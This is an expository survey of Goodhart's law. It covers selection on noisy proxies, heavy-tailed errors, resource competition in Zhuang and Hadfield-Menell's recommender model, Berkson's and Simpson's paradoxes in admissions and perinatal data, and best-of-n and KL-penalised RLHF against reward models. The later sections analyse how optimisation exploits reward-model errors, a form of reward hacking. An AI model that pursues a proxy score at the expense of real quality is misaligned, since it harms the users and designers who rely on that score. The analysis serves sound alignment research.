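Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. They make the tail lighter by taking a root of the error. With a cube root, an error above 10 requires an original error above 1,000, so the expected goal in cases with an error above 10 drops from 0.1 to 0.001. At a bar of 20, the average goal is about 0.05 with the original errors and 0.001 with the cube roots.

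This comparison holds the bar fixed. Taking a root doesn't change which cases have the largest errors, so an error above 10 is now as rare as an error above 1,000 was before, and far fewer cases pass a high bar. If the selector instead accepts the top 1% in both versions, the average goal is 0.01 with the original errors and about 3.6 with the cube roots. The cube-root errors are so small that most of the accepted cases pass because their goal is large. In both versions, the average eventually shrinks in proportion to the accepted share, so lighter tails postpone the damage for someone filling a fixed number of places.

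Majka and El-Mhamdi define two classes of outcome besides benign ones and strong ones, in which the expected goal falls to its minimum. The outcome is "no Goodhart" if the expected goal reaches its maximum and score and goal stay positively correlated among the accepted. It is weak if the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.

The labels "strong" and "weak" don't measure how much selection lowers the goal. The exponential example is strong, but its loss can't exceed 1, because the goal's average starts at 1 and its minimum is 0. Kwa's example is weak because the average stops at 1 although the goal has no maximum. The variant with noise between −2 and −1 is also weak, though its average ends one point below that of a random draw.

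Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong outcome is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems under continued optimisation. They use "strong" more broadly, for cases where the correlation turns negative and further optimisation lowers the expected goal. They think this can be avoided only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal. Developers can't check this, because they can't write down the goal and so can't know the error. Maier and colleagues add that the error can grow along any dimension that the training objective leaves unconstrained. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

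If we don't know the tail of the error distribution, we can't rule out harm, but that isn't evidence that harm is the default. A thick tail doesn't by itself make selection worse than a random draw if the errors are independent of the goal. The point about unconstrained dimensions is stronger because it gives a reason for the error to depend on the goal.

### Competition for the same resources

The fullest model of that reason comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A designer cares about several attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to an AI system. The main assumptions are:

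- The goal rises with every attribute, so each one is something the designer wants more of.
- Raising any attribute uses up part of a limited budget.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy rises with every attribute that it includes, and it omits at least one.
- The system keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the budget allows.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers included only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the feed starts out unoptimised, with high diversity and well-being, and the sum of squares always equals 100.

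| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The goal rises with the proxy at first and peaks when all four attributes are equal. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers the goal by 1.86. The error is minus the sum of diversity and well-being, the two attributes the proxy omits. It rises from −14 to 0 because raising the proxy uses up the resources that sustained them. The geometry is the same as for the earlier arc, x² + y² = 2, but the comparison is now with the system's starting state instead of a random draw.

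Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the process could not have settled, because the system could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

They also give a condition under which the loss can be as large as you like. The condition, called compactness, is that for every level of the goal, the states that are at least that good and possible with the available resources form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the attributes' lower limits. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that either needs too many resources or is worse than the chosen level. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every level of the goal, optimisation eventually pushes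 the goal down to that level or below whenever an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are the natural reason for the condition to hold. Under some further assumptions, it's enough that the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. He uses two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The goal is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. In the best state within the budget, both features are 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising the proxy gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25.

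Whether this does harm depends on the starting point. If both features start at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, because the lower limit on beauty prevents a larger drop. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not guarantee a loss. It is also not necessary for one, since it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1. The new goal ranks all states as before, and the proxy fails in the same way, but compactness no longer holds.

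Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state that maximises the goal, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. If this holds, maximising the proxy never reaches the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it started. He defends the second condition by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. For example, a university department might gain by publishing more papers that are each a little less significant, but if every paper became as insignificant as possible, no number of papers would make up for the loss.

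In the happiness example, Actual Balance separates the two starting points correctly because it requires a starting total above 4.25. But it can miss a loss when the proxy omits more than one feature. The recommender starts at 16 and ends at 14.14 because both diversity and well-being are driven to zero. Neither attribute satisfies the condition alone, since a state with none of that attribute can still reach 17.3 if the other three share the budget equally. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary.

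Neth also shows that competition for resources doesn't always hurt. If the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and the goal is x + 2y, then maximising y alone also maximises the goal, because each unit of y uses the same amount of the budget as a unit of x but adds twice as much to the goal. We can't tell from any of these results when the loss will occur, since they describe only where the process ends.

### How much the assumptions do

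The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* in 2020, but its referees were divided over how much the paper proves. One wrote that the argument depends heavily on the assumptions of strict increase, and restated the main theorem as something close to a tautology. Another fundamentally disagreed with the set-up, objecting that it implicitly assumes an AI system that can do anything, while engineers build real systems for limited tasks and test them.

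The first criticism is fair, and it helps identify what to check in a real case. If people want every omitted attribute, and each one uses resources that could raise the proxy, then maximizing the proxy sacrifices all of them. A system with limited power may never reach that maximum. A system that hasn't used its whole budget can also raise everything at once for a while. The model's budget is fixed, so it leaves out improvements in technology that would let every attribute grow.

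Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell confirm that the harm comes from the transfer of resources by blocking that transfer. If the system must hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitably built proxy is an equal gain in the goal. If the designer can also change the proxy as she goes, the system can reach the best state. Each time, she includes the attribute that currently gives the most benefit per unit of resources and the one that gives the least, and holds the rest fixed. In the recommender example, the first proxy would be revenue plus diversity, and optimizing it would move them from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5. The second would be engagement quality plus well-being, which would change in the same way and bring the total to its optimum of 20.

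This procedure requires information the designer is assumed not to have. One referee pointed out that ranking the attributes by benefit per unit of cost requires knowing the true goal, and a designer who knew the true goal could use it as the proxy. The same referee doubted that holding everything else constant is desirable, since a system that had to keep a tree at its present height would have to cut it repeatedly. Neth adds that if a designer could measure every feature, it isn't clear why she would need a proxy.

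### Whether independence is ever realistic

Critics say Kwa and Thomas's theorem implausibly assumes that X is independent of V. A proxy usually works because it was chosen for familiar conditions, and strong selection leads outside those conditions. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but the number of smiles would not indicate happiness in a world with far more artificial faces than people. An expert judge can normally recognise a good research plan, but she might not if a superhumanly clever author wrote the plan to manipulate her. The errors in these cases don't resemble random noise added to the goal.

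Kwa and Thomas accept that independence is a strong assumption and consider this breakdown outside familiar conditions the more important problem overall. They assumed independence to show that selection can lose all its gains even without this breakdown. They also expect similar results under much weaker assumptions. A critic replied that any weaker assumption would also have to be defended with a realistic situation in which it holds.

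Independence is most plausible when the error comes from something unrelated to the case, such as which referee happened to receive a paper, and least plausible when the score leaves out something people value. Many small disturbances to a complex system might also add up to roughly independent noise, but only near the system's usual state, and strong selection moves away from that state. The floor doesn't require full independence, as the capped exam showed. A selector worried about doing worse than chance mainly needs to know whether something about bad cases helps them score highly.

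### Why dependence should hurt rather than help

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has asked why anyone should expect the dependence to be harmful. That maximising a proxy is less effective than maximising the goal is nearly a tautology. That it eventually lowers the goal is a separate claim, and for every goal V where it is true, there is another goal for which the opposite is true:

V′ = 2U − V.

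In familiar conditions, the proxy U is close to V, so it is also close to V′. But wherever V is below U, V′ is above U by the same amount, so the proxy's error has the opposite sign for V′. Armstrong calls this the reverse Goodhart problem.

Armstrong also gives more natural examples. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare might use the welfare of the worst-off as a proxy, and total welfare could then grow faster than the proxy. The same happens if the proxy is the natural logarithm of the goal, since each one-point increase in the proxy multiplies the goal by about 2.7. Armstrong infers that anyone who expects harm must know something special about the goal and the proxy, because harm doesn't follow from the general properties of proxies.

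One explanation is that two quantities stay correlated only if something links them, and the link may have depended on familiar conditions. Outside those conditions the correlation disappears, and the goal returns to its average. This explains why the gains might vanish, but not why the goal would end up below where it started.

Competition for resources explains a loss because it gives the error a direction, pushing whatever the proxy omits to a minimum. In the recommender example, V′ is revenue plus engagement quality minus diversity minus well-being, and it rises from −12 to 14.14 as the system maximises its proxy. V′ would be the goal of someone who dislikes diversity and well-being. The proxy harms the designers because it omits things they want. If it had omitted only things they dislike, minimising those things would have helped. Neth's condition gives another reason for the loss,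 because when the world already has a fair amount of the omitted goods, there is more to lose than to gain from driving them to zero.

Omitted goods can also rise with the score. Suppose that an employer wants speed plus accuracy but tests only speed, and that the two are jointly normal with means of 0. Let ρ be their correlation, and let accuracy vary k times as much as speed. Then

m(u) = (1 + ρk)u.

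If conscientious applicants tend to be both fast and accurate, with ρ = 0.5 and k = 1, the goal rises by 1.5 points for each extra point of speed. If faster applicants tend to be less accurate, the goal still rises with speed as long as each extra point of speed comes with a loss of less than one point of accuracy, and it falls once ρk is below −1. In the recommender example, the trade-off between revenue and diversity varies. When revenue is at 1 and diversity at 7, diversity falls by about a seventh of a point per extra point of revenue. It falls by one point at 5 and 5, and by seven points at 7 and 1.

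## Selection on several criteria at once

Few selectors rely on a single score. A graduate school reads grades and references as well as test results, and an employer may set a test and then watch the applicant work for a month. Selecting on the score alone leaves m(u) unchanged, but selecting also on the goal, or on something related to it, changes m(u). Applicants who get in with low scores must have been strong on something else, so they are unusually good for their scores. If this effect is large enough, a score that is positively related to the goal among all applicants is negatively related to it among those accepted.

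### Berkson's paradox

In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946), the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson pointed out that two diseases that are independent in the general population can become associated among hospital patients. Later writers have often debated this effect, which they call Berkson's fallacy, paradox or bias, according to *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy* (Snoep, Morabia and colleagues, 2014).

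For example, suppose that each of two diseases affects 10% of people, independently of the other. Each disease puts half of the people who have it in hospital, and other causes put 5% of the whole population in hospital. In the population, 10% of people have the second disease, whether or not they have the first. In hospital, 14% of patients with the first disease also have the second, compared with 54% of patients without the first. A patient who doesn't have the first disease must be there for some other reason, which is often the second disease.

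Epidemiologists call hospital admission a collider because arrows from two causes meet at it in a causal diagram. Looking only at cases with a particular value of a collider creates an association between its causes, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, write that the resulting estimates reflect no causal relationship in any population, including the one that produced them. The association still holds among the hospital's patients, and a doctor there could use it to guess who has the second disease, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the diseases themselves are related.

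### Two traits and a bar on their sum

Suppose an employer adds each applicant's test score to their output in a trial month and hires those whose total exceeds a threshold. Let the test score be the proxy U and the output be the goal V, where U and V are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ.

The calculation uses the sum T = U + V, which has variance 2(1 + ρ), and the difference D = U − V, which has variance 2(1 − ρ). Their covariance is zero, so they are independent, and a bar on T doesn't change the distribution of D. If the bar reduces the variance of T by a fraction δ, then T has variance 2(1 + ρ)(1 − δ) among those hired.

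Since U = (T + D)/2 and V = (T − D)/2, the covariance of U and V is (Var T − Var D)/4, and each has variance (Var T + Var D)/4. The correlation among those hired is therefore

**[(1 + ρ)(1 − δ) − (1 − ρ)] / [(1 + ρ)(1 − δ) + (1 − ρ)].**

The correlation is negative when δ is above 2ρ/(1 + ρ). δ depends only on the share of applicants accepted. It is 0.19 if the employer accepts 95% of applicants, 0.64 for the top half and 0.83 for the top tenth. With ρ = 0.2, the correlation turns negative once the employer accepts fewer than about 87% of applicants. With ρ = 0.5, it turns negative below about 44%, and with ρ = 0.8, below about 2%.

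The table uses ρ = 0.5 and compares this rule with a bar on the test score alone.

| Share accepted | Bar on the score alone: correlation | Mean goal | Bar on the sum: correlation | Mean goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Top 95% | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Top 50% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Top 10% | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.33 | 1.52 |
| Top 1% | 0.18 | 1.33 | −0.55 | 2.31 |

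If the employer sets a minimum for the score alone, the correlation among those hired is ρ√(1 − δ)/√(1 − δρ²). This is ordinary range restriction, which leaves the slope unchanged. The correlation changes sign when the minimum applies to the sum, but the employer still gets much better workers.

A negative correlation would be a reason against a stricter bar if the bar were on the score alone, but not when it is on the sum, because the average then keeps rising as the bar gets stricter.

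### Why admission criteria seem to fail

In 1975 the psychologist Robyn Dawes published a short argument in *Science* about graduate admissions. Studies kept finding that the usual criteria correlated poorly with admitted students' later success, and at least one investigator had proposed dropping the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the standard American test for applicants to graduate school. *GRE utility for graduate school and conditioning on the dependent variable* (Razib Khan, 2017) quotes Dawes's reply that variables used to admit students "must have low correlations" with those students' success.

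Khan describes two ways this happens. The most sought-after departments can insist on very high test scores and grades, which leaves little variation in either. Many other departments admit some students with high scores and lower grades, and others with high grades and lower scores, but very few who are low on both, so scores and grades are negatively correlated among admitted students.

A standard formula, which Khan also gives, shows how much this matters. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of two criteria with success, and r their correlation with each other. The share of the variation in success that they explain together is

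R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r) / (1 − r²).

If the two criteria predict success equally well (r₁ = r₂), this simplifies to R² = 2r₁²/(1 + r). Since R² can't exceed 1, neither criterion can have a correlation with success above √((1 + r)/2). Two independent criteria that together predict success perfectly each have a correlation of 0.71 with it among all applicants. If a department admits the top tenth on their sum, r falls to −0.71 and each criterion's correlation with success falls to 0.38. Some departments are stricter. *The Science of Political Science Graduate Admissions* (King, Bruce and Gilligan, 1993) reports that Harvard's Department of Government accepted 40 to 50 of its 600 to 700 applicants, or about 7%.

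Dawes returned to the subject in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), which argues that simple weighted sums predict better than expert judgement. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with later faculty ratings of the students, while a regression formula tested on fresh data reached 0.38. A dean wrote of such figures, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied in part that such studies can include only accepted students, so their data have a restricted range and negative covariance between the predictors.

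But the same point weakens his comparison. If the committee's judgements decided who got in, selection restricted the range of those judgements more than the range of the formula's scores, so 0.19 understates how well the committee could judge applicants.

In the passage Khan quotes, Dawes says that nobody can tell whether the criteria are valid without evaluating a sample of applicants rather than of selected students. Following the careers of rejected applicants wouldn't settle the question, because rejection changes a career. Dawes proposed instead admitting some applicants without using the standard criteria, preferably at random.

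### Discarding a valid test

A selector who judges a test only by the people she accepted can easily discard a useful test. Suppose test scores U and references W are independent, each with variance 1, and an applicant's expected success is 0.5U + W. A committee weights the two equally and admits the top tenth of applicants.

Among admitted students, U and W have a correlation of −0.71, so each extra point on the test goes with references that are 0.71 points weaker. Expected success therefore changes by 0.5 − 0.71 = −0.21 per extra point. The committee sees that students with higher test scores do worse, so it drops the test. The average expected success of the next class then falls from 1.86 to 1.75. If the committee had halved the test's weight instead, the average would have risen to 1.96.

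Dropping the test can be the right decision if the test predicts success more weakly. If expected success is 0.3U + W, the slope among admitted students is −0.41, and dropping the test raises the average from 1.61 to 1.75. The committee can't tell from a negative slope alone whether dropping the test would help.

In this normal model, however, a negative slope does show that the committee gave the test too much weight. If the committee had ranked applicants by its best prediction of their success, every criterion that predicts success among applicants would still predict it among those admitted. At each test score, the admitted students are those whose predicted success exceeds the cutoff. A higher test score shifts the whole range of predictions upwards, so the average prediction among those admitted rises too.

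In *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022) simulated 10 million applicants. Each applicant has four hidden characteristics that determine the chance of completing a degree. The school sees a test score, grades, letters and a personal statement, each a noisy measure, and admits the 10% of applicants with the highest totals. If it admitted everyone, 33.4% would complete the degree.

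| The test | Correlation among the admitted | Completion using the test | Completion without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | Strongly negative | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| Valid, unrelated to the other criteria | Positive | 60% | 55.1% |
| The same, with 30% too much weight | 0.09 | 60% | 55.1% |
| Valid, related to the other criteria | 0.003 | 62.8% | 60.8% |

In the last two rows, a school that looked only at its own students would see almost no relation between test scores and completion. Dropping the test would still lower its completion rate, by 4.9 percentage points in one case and 2 in the other.

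In professional basketball, Huber and colleagues found no significant correlation between height and either points scored or Win Shares, a measure of a player's overall contribution, among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season. Short players reach the NBA only if they are exceptional at nearly everything else. Heights ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the result. The correlation was also missing within each playing position.

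### How much a missing correlation proves

Huber and colleagues conclude from their simulations that a worthless test used alongside valid criteria should correlate negatively with success among admitted students, even if the school accepts 95% of applicants. They therefore treat a finding of no correlation as evidence that the test works. They cite three studies of the GRE that found no relation between scores and degree completion and concluded that the test lacked validity. Huber and colleagues think this result supports the opposite conclusion.

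The logic is sound, but the effect is hard to detect when selection is mild. Suppose references have a correlation of 0.4 with success, the test does not predict success, and the school weights the two equally. If the school accepts 95% of applicants, the test's correlation with success among those accepted is only −0.04, and it would take about 2,500 students for that correlation to be two standard errors from zero. At 10% acceptance, the correlation is −0.22, and about 80 students would be enough. The effect looks easier to detect in the simulations because they compare each test percentile with the completion rate at that percentile, averaged over very many applicants.

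The argument also holds only if the school traded test scores off against other criteria. Huber and colleagues mention an exception in which the school sets a minimum test score but hides the actual scores from the committee. A worthless test then has no correlation with success, as expected. A researcher therefore can't interpret a missing correlation without knowing how the committee used the scores.

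Researchers often try to repair a weak correlation with a correction for range restriction. If r is the correlation among admitted students, and k is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by that among admitted students, the corrected value is

rk / √(1 + r²(k² − 1)).

This correction works when the school selects on the score alone. In the employer's example with ρ = 0.5, it turns the top tenth's 0.23 back into 0.50. But the correction cannot change the sign of r. When selection requires a minimum sum, it turns −0.33 into −0.49, which is further from the true value.

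Researchers disagree even about the size of ordinary corrected validities. The Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE, reported correlations with graduate grades averaging about 0.35, twice what several independent investigators had found. *Predictive validities* (2009) attributes the difference to a method that inflates the estimates, and also criticises the practice of adjusting correlations upward to correct for range restriction.

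Regression can correct for compensatory selection if the records are complete, although Huber and colleagues know of no technique that does. Selection that depends only on U and W does not change the expected goal at each combination of U and W. In the example of the test and references, regressing success on both criteria among the admitted students would therefore recover the true weights of 0.5 and 1. This is difficult in practice because committees also respond to things in letters and personal statements that nobody records.

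### The birth-weight paradox

Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to die in their first weeks than other babies. More than half a century ago, the epidemiologist Jacob Yerushalmy found that the opposite was true among babies with low birth weight. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, the comparison reversed at about 3,000 grams, above which smokers' babies were more likely to die. The finding raised doubts about whether smoking harmed babies at all.

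*Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* recounts that Hernández-Díaz and colleagues explained the birth-weight paradox as collider bias in 2006. Low birth weight can result from smoking, a birth defect or malnutrition. If a low-weight baby's mother didn't smoke, something else must have caused the low weight. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Tyler VanderWeele's point that these other causes may be much more dangerous.

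An invented example illustrates this with 10,000 babies of smokers and 10,000 of non-smokers. In each group, 100 babies have a birth defect that always causes low weight and kills 20% of them. Among babies without the defect, smoking raises the death rate from 0.5% to 1% at every weight, and raises the number with low weight from 400 to 900.

| | Non-smokers' babies | Smokers' babies |
|---|---|---|
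| Deaths among all 10,000 | 70 | 119 |
| Babies with low weight | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of those with a defect | 20% | 10% |
| Death rate at low weight | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Death rate at normal weight | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Smoking adds 500 low-weight babies without defects to the smokers' group, which lowers the share of that group's low-weight babies who have defects but doesn't protect any baby. The low-weight comparison reverses only if the hidden cause is quite deadly. In this example, the defect has to kill more than 5% of the babies who have it, ten times the ordinary death rate among non-smokers' babies.

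A rival account attributes the reversal to the choice of denominator. The usual death rate at a given stage of pregnancy divides deaths by the number of babies born at that stage. The fetuses-at-risk approach divides them by the number of fetuses that could have been born then. Suppose two groups each have 100,000 fetuses at 30 weeks. In the low-risk group, 300 are born that week and 30 die. In the high-risk group, 900 are born and 60 die. The death rate per birth is lower in the high-risk group, at 6.7% compared with 10%, but the rate per fetus is twice as high.

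*Towards a unified perinatal theory* (2019) attributes the crossing of the curves mainly to timing. In high-risk groups, the birth rate starts to rise earlier in pregnancy, and a larger proportion of the early babies are healthy. This is close to the collider account, since both hold that early or small babies from high-risk pregnancies are healthier on average than other early or small babies. The accounts differ on whether to look for the missing causes or change the denominator.

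The same crossing appears when researchers compare twins with single babies, or mothers with and without high blood pressure. That favours an explanation that isn't specific to smoking, but it doesn't decide between these two, and researchers are still working on the question. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* (2025) estimates that preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, has a protective direct effect on infant deaths but a harmful effect through preterm birth.

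Collider bias may contribute to a surprising result among patients without fully explaining it. In some studies, obese people with diabetes or cancer live longer than thinner people with the same disease. Collider bias could be part of the reason, because thinner cancer patients are more likely to have another cause of cancer, such as smoking. But *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer*, a review, reports a calculation by Sperrin and colleagues in which the bias was too small to account for the large effects epidemiologists observe.

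### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a relationship that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, an early textbook, has an example that comes close. A disease kills 30% of men and 60% of women, and doctors give a new treatment to 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. If the treatment does nothing, 40% of treated patients die, compared with 52.5% of untreated ones, because more of the treated are men. If it raised the death rate by five percentage points in both sexes, treated patients would still die less often overall, at 45% against 52.5%. Sex influences both treatment and death, so looking at men and women separately corrects the comparison. Birth weight, by contrast, is partly an effect of smoking, and splitting the babies by weight creates the misleading comparison.

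Studies of admission tests can have both problems. Huber and colleagues point out that rich universities tend to admit students with higher scores and also to give them more support, which helps them finish. Combining universities can therefore hide a negative correlation between scores and finishing within each university, or even make the overall correlation positive. Analysing each university separately removes that distortion, but each analysis still includes only the students its admissions committee chose.

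## Best-of-n sampling and training against a reward model

Developers of language models want answers that people would judge good, but they can't ask a person about every answer a model might write. So they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the answer scoring r₁ is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). The score is the proxy U, and the answer's real quality is the goal V.

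### Two ways to favour high scores

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Let F(u) be the share of the model's answers to this prompt that score below u. An answer with score u is kept if the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability F(u)^(n−1). Any of the n answers could be the one kept, so best-of-n multiplies the frequency of answers with score u by nF(u)^(n−1). With n = 10, answers at the 99th percentile become about nine times as common and median answers about fifty times rarer.

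KL divergence measures how far this moves the outputs from the original ones:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log[P(z)/Q(z)].

Here Q(z) is the original probability of answer z, and P(z) is its probability after optimisation. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n, P/Q is nF^(n−1), and F is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among the original answers. Writing y for F and integrating from 0 to 1,

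**KL = ∫ n y^(n−1) log(n y^(n−1)) dy = log n − (n − 1)/n.**

The formula gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 3.6 at n = 100 and 8.0 at n = 8,192. If answers can repeat or tie, it is an upper bound. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, credits that result to Beirami and colleagues.

The alternative is to change the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the model to raise its expected score, minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the original model π₀. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the ideal result of this training,

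π(z) = π₀(z) e^(U(z)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A large λ keeps the model close to the original, and a small λ concentrates it on the highest-scoring answers.

Both methods multiply an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its score and never falls as the score rises. So for a given prompt, they leave m(u) unchanged, as a threshold does. Raising n or lowering λ shifts probability towards higher scores, so expected quality can fall only if m(u) falls somewhere.

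For ideal training, the rate of change has a simple form. Let s = 1/λ, so that a higher s means a weaker penalty. Differentiating the expected quality gives

**dE[V]/ds = Cov(V, U),**

where the covariance is over the answers the trained model currently gives. A weaker penalty lowers quality exactly when higher scores go with lower quality among those answers. With a threshold, the correlation among the accepted cases can turn negative well before their average peaks. With KL-penalised training, the two happen at the same λ.

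### Three possible answers

Gans gives a small example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Original probability | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature. That feature is 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.0 for C, which is enough to give C the highest score even though it is the worst answer. Across the model's ordinary answers, score and quality have a correlation of 0.88, and two thirds of 20-answer samples contain no C.

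Under best-of-n, B wins only if all n answers are B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. C wins whenever it appears, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The expected quality is therefore

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| n | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 | 0 |
| 2 | 72% | 24% | 4% | 0.808 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.844 | 0.47 |
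| 10 | 82% | 0.1% | 18% | 0.808 | 0.82 |
| 19 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 0.741 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.466 | 3.10 |

Quality peaks at n = 4. Until then, extra samples mostly replace B with A. After that, B is rarely selected, and extra samples mostly replace A with C. From n = 19 onwards, the developer would do better to take the model's first answer. If the error were independent of quality, selection would do no worse than a random draw. Here the error depends on quality. It is −0.28 for A, −0.12 for B and +0.24 for C, the worst answer.

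Gans uses the example to show what happens in training. As λ shrinks towards zero, quality first rises to 0.862 at λ = 0.035, which is higher than best-of-n ever gets. Quality then falls, dropping below its starting value only when λ is under about 0.008, and approaches 0.4 as the model comes to give only answer C.

Training does better here because it depends on the size of the scores, while best-of-n depends only on their order. C scores only 0.02 higher than A, so training favours it only slightly until λ is very small. If C scored 1.0 instead of 0.64, the best-of-n results wouldn't change, but the highest quality training could reach would drop from 0.862 to 0.754.

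### Errors unrelated to quality

The exponential form of the training solution has another consequence. If the score is U = V + X, the factor e^(U/λ) splits into e^(V/λ) and e^(X/λ). Among the trained model's answers, the density of quality v is then proportional to

p(v) · e^(v/λ) · E[e^(X/λ) | V = v],

where p(v) is the density among the original model's answers. Gans derives this formula for a score made up of quality and a spurious feature. If the error is independent of quality, the last term is the same for every v and cancels out. The trained model's quality is then exactly what it would have been if the developer had trained on V itself with the same λ, and it never falls as λ shrinks.

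The cancellation requires E[e^(X/λ)] to be finite. This holds at every λ if the error is normal, but only when λ is larger than the mean error if the error is exponentially distributed.

With best-of-n, by contrast, the average goal can fall as n grows. In the earlier example of rare large errors, the goal was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error was +1 in 1% of cases, −1 in another 1%, and zero otherwise. Under best-of-n, the average goal rises from 0.50 to 0.88 at n = 15, falls to 0.70 at n = 175, and climbs back to 0.90 at n = 1,000. Under ideal training on the same score, it rises continuously as λ falls. At λ = 0.1 it is 0.90, even though more than 99% of the answers have an error of +1. Training makes overrated answers common, but it favours the good ones among them as strongly as it favours good answers in general.

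If a well-trained model gets worse as its penalty weakens, either the reward model's errors depend on quality or E[e^(X/λ)] is infinite, where X is the error and λ is the penalty's weight. This expectation is infinite for every long-tailed error.

### Why a KL penalty fails with long tails

A KL penalty does not reliably prevent a model from exploiting errors in the reward model when the score has a long tail. The penalty is expected to work because answers that exploit such errors are usually rare, and making rare answers common increases the KL divergence. But Kwa and colleagues prove that with a long-tailed score, for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some model reaches the target within the limit.

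Their proof takes a very high score t and raises the chance of scoring above it to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score, and its cost in KL is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

With a long tail, the logarithm of 1/P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount shrinks to zero as t rises. Suppose that P(U > t) = 1/t² for t above 1, which gives an average score of 2. A model that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, instead of one in a million, has an average score of about 22 and a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the original model. A model that scores above a million once in 100,000 answers, instead of once in a trillion, has the same average and a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. If scores were normally distributed, raising the average by 20 standard deviations would require at least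 200 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality has a light tail, a KL divergence near zero leaves average quality near its starting value. The trained model then has an enormous average score but is no better than the original. As with the conditioning theorem for long-tailed errors, the benefit of optimisation is lost, but quality needn't fall below where it started.

They point out that such models are only one of many families that score well, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A reward with a fixed maximum prevents the problem but can introduce another. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to account for the very large gains and losses that matter most.

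Researchers tested whether real reward models have long tails by examining two open ones, a small model built on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the results were ambiguous for Starling's scores on random tokens.

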